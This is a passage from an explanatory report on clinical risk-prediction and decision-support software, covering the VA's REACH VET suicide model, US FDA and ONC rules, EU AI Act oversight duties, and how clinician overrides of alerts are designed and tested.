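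The threshold is therefore a rank rather than a fixed level of risk, so a veteran with the same score could be on the list at one hospital but not at another. The advantage is that each facility's list is proportional to its size, so staff have some chance of working through it.

A coordinator at each facility receives the names and passes them to the patients' clinicians. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) write in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* that the clinician should then review the patient's treatment, contact the patient and work with them on any improvements, such as a safety plan or closer monitoring of stressful events. The clinician should record these steps in a standard note. The score triggers the review, but the clinician and patient decide what changes to make, if any.

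Staff reviewed the care of 46 percent of flagged patients in March 2017 and 88 percent in December 2018. That December, they tried to contact 86 percent and reached about 61 percent.

The programme is hard to evaluate because people often enter the top tier during a crisis and would tend to improve anyway. McCarthy and colleagues compared each flagged patient's six months before the flag with the six months after it, then compared that change with the change among patients just below the threshold, in the top 0.3 to 0.1 percent. They also ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015 to see how the two groups had differed before the programme existed.

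REACH VET was associated with fewer psychiatric admissions, fewer missed appointments and more new safety plans. The share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 5 percentage points more than expected. Without adjustment for age and sex, the drop was 2 points, so the estimated benefit depends a good deal on the statistical model.

There was no sign of fewer deaths. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 flagged patients (0.28 percent) died by suicide, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25 percent) in the equivalent group before the programme. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and again found no association between the programme and suicide. Their two-year estimate was an 8 percent lower risk, but the data are compatible with anything from a 32 percent reduction to a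 24 percent increase. They calculate that detecting a 10 percent difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients.

Even a very successful programme of this kind could prevent only a small share of suicides. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* reports that 98.1 percent of suicides among VA patients occurred in people the model had not flagged. That is almost inevitable when the model flags one patient in a thousand. If those patients had 30 times the average risk, as an early version of the model suggested, they would still account for only 3 percent of suicides.

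### Whom the first model overlooked

In March 2024 the charity Disabled American Veterans warned that the model used male veterans as its baseline and did not account for military sexual trauma. According to GovExec (2024), one in three women and one in 50 men in VA care have told a clinician that they experienced it. The Markup's *VA uses a suicide prevention algorithm to decide who gets extra help* (2024) reported that The Fuller Project, a news organisation, had found that the model gave priority to White men. A VA official told the reporters that the agency had considered military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables but left it out.

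The VA introduced REACH VET 2.0 in 2025. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new version adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as risk factors and removes race and ethnicity. Both mortality evaluations concern the earlier model, so it is unclear whether the new one does better.

A model built to predict deaths could score men as higher risk without making any statistical mistake, if men in its data died by suicide more often than women. But the VA uses the model to distribute help, so a woman in serious distress could miss out because other women die by suicide less often. A clinician's power to override the model does little for patients who aren't on its list, as was also the case with the score that ranked patients by health-care costs.

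### Offering more care or rationing it

Supporters of programmes like REACH VET can answer the English objections by saying that the score is used only to add care. An unflagged veteran can still see a psychiatrist, make a safety plan or go to an emergency department. If the model misses more than half of the people at risk, or even 98 percent, those people get the care they would have got anyway. But if a clinic uses a low score to discharge someone, a patient whose risk the model missed loses care.

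NICE's wording doesn't make this distinction. A hospital that used a score to choose which self-harm patients got extra support would still be using it to predict future self-harm, and arguably to decide who should be offered treatment. Spittal and colleagues also oppose using models to allocate intensive services, because the services would go mostly to people who don't need them and miss most of those who will harm themselves.

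That argument is weaker when the extra service is cheap. Spittal and colleagues describe a simulation in which a programme of active contact and follow-up could be cost-effective if the test used to select patients had 95 percent specificity and at least 17 percent sensitivity. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the minimum sensitivity was 36 percent. The average model in their review appears to meet both requirements. They reply that many patients below the threshold could also have benefited. That is true, but it supports offering the service to everyone, if there are enough staff.

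Offering care to everyone is realistic only in some settings. NICE's guidance concerns people who have just harmed themselves, about 16 percent of whom will do so again within a year. A hospital can reasonably aim to give each of them a full assessment. The VA scores nearly seven million people, most of whom are in no danger of suicide, and it can't review all their treatment every month. A score seems easier to defend for finding people at risk in a very large population than for choosing between patients who have already come for help.

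Staff time is limited, however, and time spent on flagged patients is unavailable to others. If REACH VET drew care away from other patients, those just below the threshold would probably be affected. They are also the evaluation's comparison group, so harm to them would make the programme look better than it was. There is little sign that this happened. Their six-month suicide rate was 0.16 percent during the programme and 0.18 percent before it. In both groups, the change in mental health visits after identification was about three visits per patient lower than in the earlier period, which suggests that care was constrained generally, not moved from one group to the other. Patients with much lower risk scores could still have lost out in ways the study didn't measure.

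A score can also limit who gets care even if nobody planned to use it that way. If every patient's record shows a score, a tired doctor may stop asking questions when it is low. Spittal and colleagues worry that risk assessment is "falsely reassuring" in this way. REACH VET partly avoids the problem by sending staff only the names of people in the top tier, so no one else gets a "low risk" label.

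### Using a score to start a conversation

Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee have tried using a risk score to prompt clinicians to ask about suicide. In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) tested the hospital's model on 77,973 patients. The model predicted suicide attempts within 30 days well in non-psychiatric settings, but its performance varied between settings, and the researchers advise recalibrating it before using it somewhere new.

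The hospital then connected the model to alerts in its outpatient neurology clinics. Walsh (2023) explains in *Implementation barriers to suicide prevention-focused clinical decision support* that such support might help most where suicide prevention is not a usual part of care. The randomised trial that followed, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues' *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025), compared interruptive and passive alerts for prompting clinicians to screen patients. This use of prediction is modest, because the score doesn't determine anyone's treatment and a neurologist who disagrees with an alert can choose not to act on it. But more screening is only useful if it leads to effective help, and the VA's experience shows how many patients it would take to detect an effect on deaths.

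A score based on health records has the advantage of not depending on what the patient is willing to say. The *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* of a suicide-risk model in three US health systems notes that screening typically starts with a questionnaire and may end there if the patient denies thoughts of death or self-harm. NHS England warns that people may deny such thoughts out of shame or fear. A flag from the score could give the clinician a reason to ask again, more carefully.

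### What happens to the person who is flagged

McCarthy and colleagues describe in detail what VA staff should do after a flag, but not what they should tell the veteran, who can decline the help whatever he is told. A clinician could accurately say that a computer program has placed him in the top 0.1 percent for suicide risk, but this would probably frighten him unless the clinician added that about 399 of every 400 people in that group did not die by suicide in the next six months. Or the clinician could ask how he is and whether his treatment is working, which is kinder, but he would not know why the clinician had called.

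The harm from a false flag depends mainly on what staff do next. With a risk of one in 400, acting is worthwhile only if it does about 400 times as much good in a true case as harm in a false one. A friendly call and a review of the patient's prescriptions might meet that standard. Hospital admission almost certainly would not, and the NICE committee judged that for people who have self-harmed, it generally carries more risk of distress than potential benefit. Fear of admission also stops people from talking about suicidal feelings, so a heavy-handed response to a false flag could make the patient less honest the next time someone asks.

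Veterans could find the flags from some other VA tools less welcome than a phone call. GovExec (2025) lists one that identifies veterans who have an active opioid use disorder and access to a gun. A veteran might reasonably want to know who can see that flag and what they may do about it.

The harm to a patient the score misses depends on whether anyone takes the missing flag as a sign of low risk. A veteran who isn't on the REACH VET list gets the same care as before. But one parent quoted by NHS England said their son's assessment consisted of "three crude questions from a checklist". He was rated "low risk" and took his own life the next day.

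## What does the law require of the clinician's final say?

England's guidelines advise against any use of suicide risk scores in treatment decisions. US and European law mostly allows hospitals to use risk scores, but the conditions depend on whether a clinician can check and reject the result. US law does not require a clinician to have the final say. In 2018, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised an autonomous system for detecting diabetic retinopathy. The clinician's role matters more in determining whether the FDA examines the software at all.

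### The four conditions in US law

Software intended for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device in the United States, and many devices need FDA review before anyone can sell them. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support out of that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the Act's four conditions. Software falls outside device law only if it meets all of them:

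1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

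The first condition keeps software that analyses medical images under device law, even if a radiologist can easily check its output. A program that looks for tumours in a mammogram is a device, but one that reads the radiologist's written report and lists options for follow-up may not be. The FDA similarly treats a single blood glucose result as medical information and the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, though it accepts that there is a continuum between the two. Software that advises patients or their carers directly is always a device, because the third condition covers only health professionals.

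Ruth's sepsis alert would not qualify either. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a clinician. This holds even if the doctor is free to dismiss the alert. The guidance is not binding, though. Hospitals also often build such scores themselves, outside regulation, as Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out about emergency departments.

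### What a clinician must be able to review

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling tell clinicians:

- what the tool is for, and which clinicians and patients it is meant for
- which data it needs, how to obtain them and why they are relevant
- how the developer built and tested it, in plain language, including where the data came from and what the validation studies found
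- what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

A proprietary or machine-learning model can qualify if the explanation is good enough for the intended user. The FDA also wants developers to put the most important information first, so clinicians don't have to search through pages of detail.

One of the agency's hypothetical tools lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It passes because it names the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match their criteria and flags missing information. Another tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the radiologist's report and the rest of the patient's record. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and clearly states its purpose and intended users. It still fails because it doesn't disclose which information it takes from the record or which variables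 most influenced its advice. It also omits details of the training cases, such as breast density and ethnicity, so a clinician can't judge whether the results apply to her patients.

The list of inputs may be the most useful of these items at the bedside. Ruth's doctor, for example, needs to know whether the model already accounts for recent surgery before she treats it as a reason to lower the estimate. A summary of the validation studies helps less then, because it describes groups of patients.

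### Why 24 hours makes a difference

The FDA does not accept that software meets the fourth condition if clinicians will use it for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because they are unlikely to have time to review the basis. Its guidance contains several pairs of nearly identical tools:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours from the same data |
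| Recommends conservative care or referral to a spine surgeon for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury, where the patient may need immediate treatment |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during the operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

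The cardiovascular tool uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test result. If the developer shortens the prediction period to 24 hours, these inputs stay the same, but the developer has to comply with device rules.

Even the longer-range version isn't fully outside the legal definition of a device. The FDA interprets the third condition as excluding software that gives a specific output or directive rather than options for the clinician to consider. But it has said it does not intend to enforce the rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency could reverse that policy without a change in the law.

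The FDA treats urgent tools differently because of automation bias. It argues that the bias increases when people have to act quickly, since they can't give enough thought to other information. That is plausible, although the guidance cites only one source for it, a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings.

The time until the predicted event is also a rough guide to how long a clinician has to think. A doctor who learns that a patient may have a heart attack within 24 hours could have half an hour to review the record, while a family doctor discussing a ten-year risk may have two minutes left in a short appointment. The FDA doesn't set 24 hours as a general limit, and it counts a tool that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical without mentioning any period.

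Automation bias also includes failing to act when the software gives no prompt. In that case the doctor has no recommendation whose basis she could review.

When software is classed as a medical device, the FDA can demand evidence about the software itself. Device status doesn't give a doctor on a night shift more time to check the output, but requiring that evidence makes sense if the doctor is unlikely to catch the software's mistakes.

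### Did the 2026 guidance weaken the safeguard?

Under the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, software outside device law could offer only a list of treatment recommendations, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The agency now also tolerates a single recommendation if it is the only clinically appropriate one. This matters especially for risk scores, because the 2022 guidance counted a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, which was enough to make the software a device.

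According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA kept its restriction on urgent decisions but moved it from the third condition to the fourth. Critics had objected that none of the Act's conditions covered urgency. The agency justifies the new placement by arguing that a clinician in a hurry can't review anything independently.

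Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets companies sell more products without FDA review. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental.

The change arguably makes doctors more likely to accept a wrong answer. A doctor who sees a single answer instead of a list isn't reminded of the alternatives and may be more inclined to agree. The developer also makes the initial decision that only one option is appropriate, without the FDA having checked. One of the FDA's examples is a diagnostic tool that can show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If a patient does have one of those improbable diseases, the doctor needs to override the software, but the disease would no longer appear on the screen.

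On the other hand, requiring software to list a second antibiotic that nobody should prescribe doesn't protect patients, and a tired doctor could choose it. The old rule was also a weak safeguard because it allowed ranked lists, so a developer could already put its preferred answer first. Tools that give a single answer must still show the basis for it and can't be for urgent use.

The new policy probably weakens the safeguard, but only slightly. A larger weakness predates 2026. Developers decide for themselves whether their software meets the four conditions, and the FDA doesn't review the explanation before the product goes on sale. The exemption therefore relies on clinicians to catch errors, with no prior FDA check that the software gives them a realistic chance of doing so.

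### Labels inside the health record

Until recently, the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) required much of the same information for a wider range of tools, as a condition of certifying electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96 percent of US hospitals use certified systems, according to National Law Review.

ONC's HTI-1 rule set requirements for predictive decision support. The definition, quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. It would cover a sepsis score in a certified electronic health record whether or not the score was a medical device.

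From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each such tool they supplied. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, and how well it performed. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds out-of-scope uses, and notes that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

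ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, abolishes these requirements from 28 December. Developers will no longer have to support source attributes, let users see and modify them, or meet the risk-management requirements, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. They can still provide the information voluntarily, and a hospital can require it in a contract. ONC may propose further changes before the end of 2026, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

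ONC's reasons included reports from developers that most clinical users did not engage with the attributes. This is plausible, since a doctor responding to a sepsis alert is unlikely to open a page about training data. But the hospital's experts could use the same page when deciding whether to buy the tool or where to set the threshold, and those decisions affect every patient. According to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, the American Hospital Association, whose members would do this work, asked ONC to keep the requirements.

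### The duty not to discriminate

Hospitals have lost this source of information but still have a legal duty that depends on it. A federal civil rights regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits health organisations that receive federal health funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools" on grounds of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's online text of the regulation, still included this section in July 2026.

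The definition covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* gives the example of a triage flowchart. Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts both to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure protected characteristics and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. If a hospital breaks the rules and doesn't correct the violation, the government can begin proceedings to cut off its federal funds.

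The Epic sepsis model uses age, so a hospital that has it would need to consider whether it treats older patients unfairly. The rule doesn't ban age as an input, and removing age could make the score less accurate for the patients the rule is meant to protect. A hospital could start with Tuttle and colleagues' finding that the model's alerts were less often right for older patients, but the rule doesn't specify what "reasonable efforts" involve.

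The duty to search also focuses on a tool's inputs, so it can miss the source of a bias. The cost-based score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied disadvantaged Black patients without using race. A hospital that only checked whether race was an input would find nothing wrong with such a tool, though the general ban on discrimination could still apply to it.

The law firm DLA Piper (2024) explained that the Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the regulation, had expected hospitals to learn about a tool's inputs from the developers of certified health records. After HTI-5, hospitals will have to rely on contracts, published studies or whatever the developer chooses to disclose. A clinician's power to override the tool isn't much of a substitute for this information, because she sees patients one at a time and may never notice that the tool is wrong more often about one group.

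### What European law will require

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review software's reasoning can help exclude the software from regulation. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead requires that clinicians be able to override "high-risk" AI. For medical devices, that category covers AI that needs an outside assessment under device law, which includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

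Article 14 applies to the developer, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
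- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

These abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate", so a tool that ranks patients for a routine phone call could have lighter oversight than one that recommends surgery. The article doesn't require a clinician to review every output, but data-protection law limits some fully automated decisions.

Article 26 requires a hospital using the system to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer.

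The requirement of authority and support could be demanding. Suppose Ruth's hospital lets the night doctor cancel a sepsis order but expects her to phone a senior colleague each time. The software may comply with Article 14, since the cancel button works. The hospital could still fall short under Article 26, because a junior doctor who has to phone a senior colleague whenever she disagrees with the software arguably lacks the authority to override it. The requirements don't apply yet, so it is unknown how strictly regulators will interpret "authority" and "support".

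The AI Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include triaging emergency patients, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The law firm Freshfields notes that the technical standards developers need to demonstrate compliance would not have been ready by the original date.

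The Omnibus excluded AI in machinery from the high-risk rules but kept medical devices in, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. In a separate proposal to revise the medical device regulations, made in December 2025, the European Commission would move medical devices to a section of the AI Act where most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly. The Commission would instead take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when making rules under device law. If the European Parliament and the member states agree, Article 14 might apply to medical devices only through those later rules, and the hospital's duties under Article 26 might not apply to them at all.

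### Whether the override works

These laws are much more specific about giving clinicians the means to disagree than about whether clinicians use those means well. The Cures Act's fourth condition concerns what the developer intends the software to enable, so a tool can meet it even if no doctor ever reads the explanation. The AI Act goes further by mentioning automation bias and requiring training, but clinicians who are aware of the bias may still fail to resist it. Neither law limits how often clinicians may wrongly accept or override a tool's output, or specifically requires hospitals to count these errors.

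Testing with real users could show whether clinicians notice mistakes. The FDA says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to find out whether they meet the fourth condition. Under the "safety-enhanced design" requirement in ONC's certification programme, developers tested their finished products with users and reported the results. According to National Law Review, ONC's HTI-5 replaces this testing with an attestation, so developers will only have to declare that they meet the requirement.

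Suppose two hospitals install the same sepsis alert, with the same labelling, training and cancel button. At one, doctors dismiss nearly every alert within seconds. At the other, they give antibiotics whenever it appears, partly because they fear a malpractice claim if they don't. Both hospitals let their doctors override the alert, and both could comply with these rules without finding out how many patients were harmed because doctors overrode it wrongly or failed to override it when they should have.

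## How is an override built and tested?

The EU AI Act will require high-risk software to let clinicians reject its advice, but it leaves developers and hospitals to decide how this works on the screen. Small design choices, such as whether a doctor can close a warning with one click, may affect how often she follows it. Much of the evidence comes from medication alerts, which warn prescribers about allergies, doses or drugs that interact. Most of them use fixed rules rather than AI, but researchers have studied doctors' responses to them for about twenty years.

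### Passive, dismissible and blocking alerts

A passive alert stays in the record until somebody looks at it. Ruth's 9 percent risk of sepsis could appear as a coloured number next to her name, which would not disturb the night doctor but might go unnoticed until morning. An interruptive alert makes sure the doctor sees the risk, but it may interrupt her while she is prescribing for someone else. The suicide-screening trial at Vanderbilt compared these two designs.

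Interruptive alerts also differ in how hard they are to get past. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 prescriptions that rule-based software had flagged at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The hospital used three levels of warning:

| What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
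|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the message was only a reminder) | 52,146 | 1% |
| Change the prescription or give a reason for keeping it | 68,341 | 54% |
| Change the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

Stronger warnings stopped far more prescriptions, but the hospital did not assign warning levels at random. It presumably reserved blocking warnings for the clearest mistakes, which doctors would have been more willing to correct anyway. The study also counted every stopped prescription as a success, without checking whether the patient was better off.

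The system's effect also depended on the subject of the warning. It stopped 68 percent of the prescriptions it flagged for dose or frequency, but under 2 percent of those it flagged because the drug seemed wrong for the patient's condition. This may be because a wrong dose is often a slip, while a doctor usually has a reason for choosing a drug. The two kinds of warning may also have differed in strength.

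A blocking alert, or "hard stop", removes the override. Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) note in *SimClinician* that hard stops disrupt work and often lead to unsafe workarounds. A doctor might enter a false diagnosis to get an order through. They describe "soft stops", such as an extra click or a short justification, as a compromise.

Blocking is easiest to defend when the software is almost always right and the mistake it prevents is dangerous. Ruth's alert is far less accurate than that. If the doctor couldn't continue without ordering antibiotics, about 91 of every 100 patients with Ruth's score would get them for sepsis they were never going to develop.

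### Default orders and required reasons

With active acceptance, nothing happens until the doctor places the order. A default order goes ahead unless she cancels it, even if she hasn't noticed it, which helps the patient when the advice is right and harms the patient when it is wrong.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines alerts for patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians overrode 43 percent of the alerts when the painkiller came from an order set, a ready-made bundle of orders, and 37 percent when it didn't. The difference is small and could have other causes, but it fits the idea that people tend to leave a prepared order alone.

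Many systems also ask for a reason before they let a clinician override. This could make the clinician think again, and it leaves a record that others can check. In Shanghai, the system stopped 3 percent of prescriptions with a written reason and 41 percent of those without one. These figures can't separate the two effects, because at the middle level of warning, doctors got a prescription issued by writing a reason.

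Clinicians' reasons for overriding alerts vary in quality. At two Saudi hospitals, clinicians overrode 95 percent of 4.4 million medication alerts and gave no reason for 37.7 percent, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the most common reasons were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

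A promise to monitor is useful mainly if someone checks that the monitoring happened. Earlier tolerance is more informative and can strongly affect decisions. Clinicians overrode 60 percent of the painkiller alerts for patients who had already taken such a drug, but only about 4 percent for the others. A developer who learned this could show the patient's earlier use in the alert, or stop sending the alert when that use makes it irrelevant.

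Giving a reason also takes time, so if a doctor has to justify rejecting the advice but not accepting it, agreeing is quicker. In *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), Singh, Gupta and colleagues at the health-care company Altitude recommend structured answers that take one or two clicks. They consider even ten seconds per answer intolerable when a clinician handles dozens of recommendations an hour.

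### First opinions, abstention and escalation

Software can show its advice straight away or only after the clinician has recorded her own view. The second design prevents the software from influencing her first opinion and lets the hospital see later whether the advice changed it. This suits tasks like reading a scan, where a doctor will form an opinion anyway, but not Ruth's alert, which is meant to draw attention to a patient the doctor wasn't thinking about. Researchers have run experiments on when to show advice, but even if delaying it helps, a hospital has to find time for an extra step in every case.

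A tool can also abstain, or give no answer, when its confidence is low. The bone-marrow software that classified a cell with 52 percent confidence, for example, could leave that cell to the pathologist. Suppose an image-reading tool is wrong about 100 of 1,000 scans. If it abstains on the 200 scans where its confidence is lowest, and those include 60 of the errors, it is wrong about 40 of the remaining 800. Its error rate falls from 10 percent to 5 percent on the scans it still reads.

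The clinicians must read the other 200 scans without help, and these are probably the hardest. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of transfer a handover and points out that the person taking over needs to understand the situation well enough to do so safely. Abstaining also doesn't prevent errors in the answers the model gives with high confidence. Clinicians might even check the 800 answers less carefully, because they expect the tool to have set aside the doubtful cases.

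The system can also send the disagreement to a colleague. When a pharmacist was online at the Shanghai hospital, the system forwarded some of the prescriptions that a doctor had chosen to keep, along with the doctor's reason. The pharmacist had 30 seconds to respond before the prescription went through. Pharmacists received 1,384 prescriptions and did not respond in time to 295. Of the rest, they approved 868 and objected to 220. Doctors accepted 160 of the objections and rejected 60, which they could do by writing another reason.

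The pharmacists agreed with the doctor about four times out of five, so either most of these overrides were reasonable or 30 seconds was too short to find the problem. We can't tell which from the study. Letting prescriptions through after 30 seconds keeps patients from waiting, but the second check then fails at the busiest times, when mistakes may be more likely.

### Switching the tool off

Dismissing an alert for one patient does not fix the fault that caused it, so the alert can still appear for the next patient. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to help nurses identify patients with suicidal thoughts. It responded to diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list rather than to the reason for the admission.

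Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct a single output from people who can change the system. In their example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist decides about each patient, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a safety officer watches for declining performance. At least one of them needs the authority to turn the software off, and staff need to know how to work without it.

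*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital that surveyed its doctors about 35 types of prescription alert and then removed only two, which it considered unimportant for safety. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their AI models in routine practice.

### How many overrides are justified

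The studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues reported average override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 percent. In many of them, pharmacists or doctors then used written criteria and patients' records to judge whether a sample of the overrides was appropriate. The overall share they approved ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent, and for some types of alert it fell lower still:

| Type of alert | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
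|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Drugs for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

These ranges are too wide for a typical figure to mean much. Two of the studies, both of outpatient prescribing, show the contrast better. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians overrode 60 percent of drug-interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 68 percent of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. The sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so these clinicians were often right to dismiss the alerts.

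The second study, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, looked at alerts about drugs that can be dangerous for patients with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode 78 percent of the alerts, but reviewers judged only 85 of 289 overrides (29 percent) appropriate. Most of the appropriate overrides were for patients whose kidney function had dropped only temporarily or was fluctuating around the limit.

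High override rates often reflect poor alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers checked 382 alerts about 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often dismissed and found only 7.3 percent clinically relevant. A doctor who overrode 90 percent of such alerts could be doing her job well. Pharmacists in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* judged the content of 17.3 percent of 647 alerts inappropriate, even though nearly all the alerts were marked high severity. Some warned about drugs containing only tiny amounts of potassium.

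Bad alerts may also make doctors worse at responding to good ones. The two Saudi hospitals generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs doctors ordered for inpatients. In a survey of British nurses described in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than ten. This doesn't establish cause, since busier wards could produce both more alerts and less vigilance. Some overrides do hurt patients. Only five of the 23 studies examined harm from drugs, but all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of it.

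### Silent running

The safest first test in a hospital is a silent trial, in which the software processes data from current patients but clinicians don't see its output. *The silent trial* describes one for a model designed to detect obstructive hydronephrosis (kidney swelling caused by a blockage) in infants. The model's AUROC was 0.90 during development but 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent-trial datasets.

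No patient's care depended on the model while it was failing. Silent running also prevents alerts from changing the outcomes they are supposed to predict. A hospital can count how many alerts each shift would have received and adjust the threshold before staff have to respond to any. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an English hospital service used silent results to choose settings for its X-ray software and to prepare the safety documents for live use.

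Hospitals often use silent trials narrowly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published trials and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most trials reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the output against what was actually wrong with the patients. Researchers also paid relatively little attention to how people would use the software.

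A silent trial can't test an override, because the doctors don't see the software's advice and so can't reject it. A hospital could review the cases where the software and the doctors disagreed to estimate which overrides would have been right, but it couldn't tell whether the doctors would have changed their minds if they had seen the advice.

### Simulation with planted errors

A hospital can test whether clinicians override the software appropriately by giving them realistic cases in which some of the advice is deliberately wrong. Suppose 20 doctors each assess 50 past cases, and the software's advice is wrong in ten of them. The hospital counts how often the doctors follow the ten wrong answers and how often they reject the 40 correct ones. It needs both counts because a doctor who rejected everything would catch all ten errors without telling good advice from bad. A comparison group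 should assess the same cases without advice, since doctors might get some of them wrong anyway.

The errors must be believable and fairly rare. If one answer in five is wrong, doctors will soon become more suspicious than they would be at work. But if the software is wrong in only 2 percent of cases, each doctor would have to assess 500 cases to see ten errors. A hospital can partly solve this by spreading the cases over many doctors and pooling the results. Even then, a simulation leaves out some of the work. Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* that the operator chooses which images the AI receives in live ultrasound, but not in an experiment with stored images.

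Besides planting errors to see whether people notice them, testers can try to confuse the model to see when it fails. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends using images with severe distortion from metal implants, or anatomy unlike anything in the training data.

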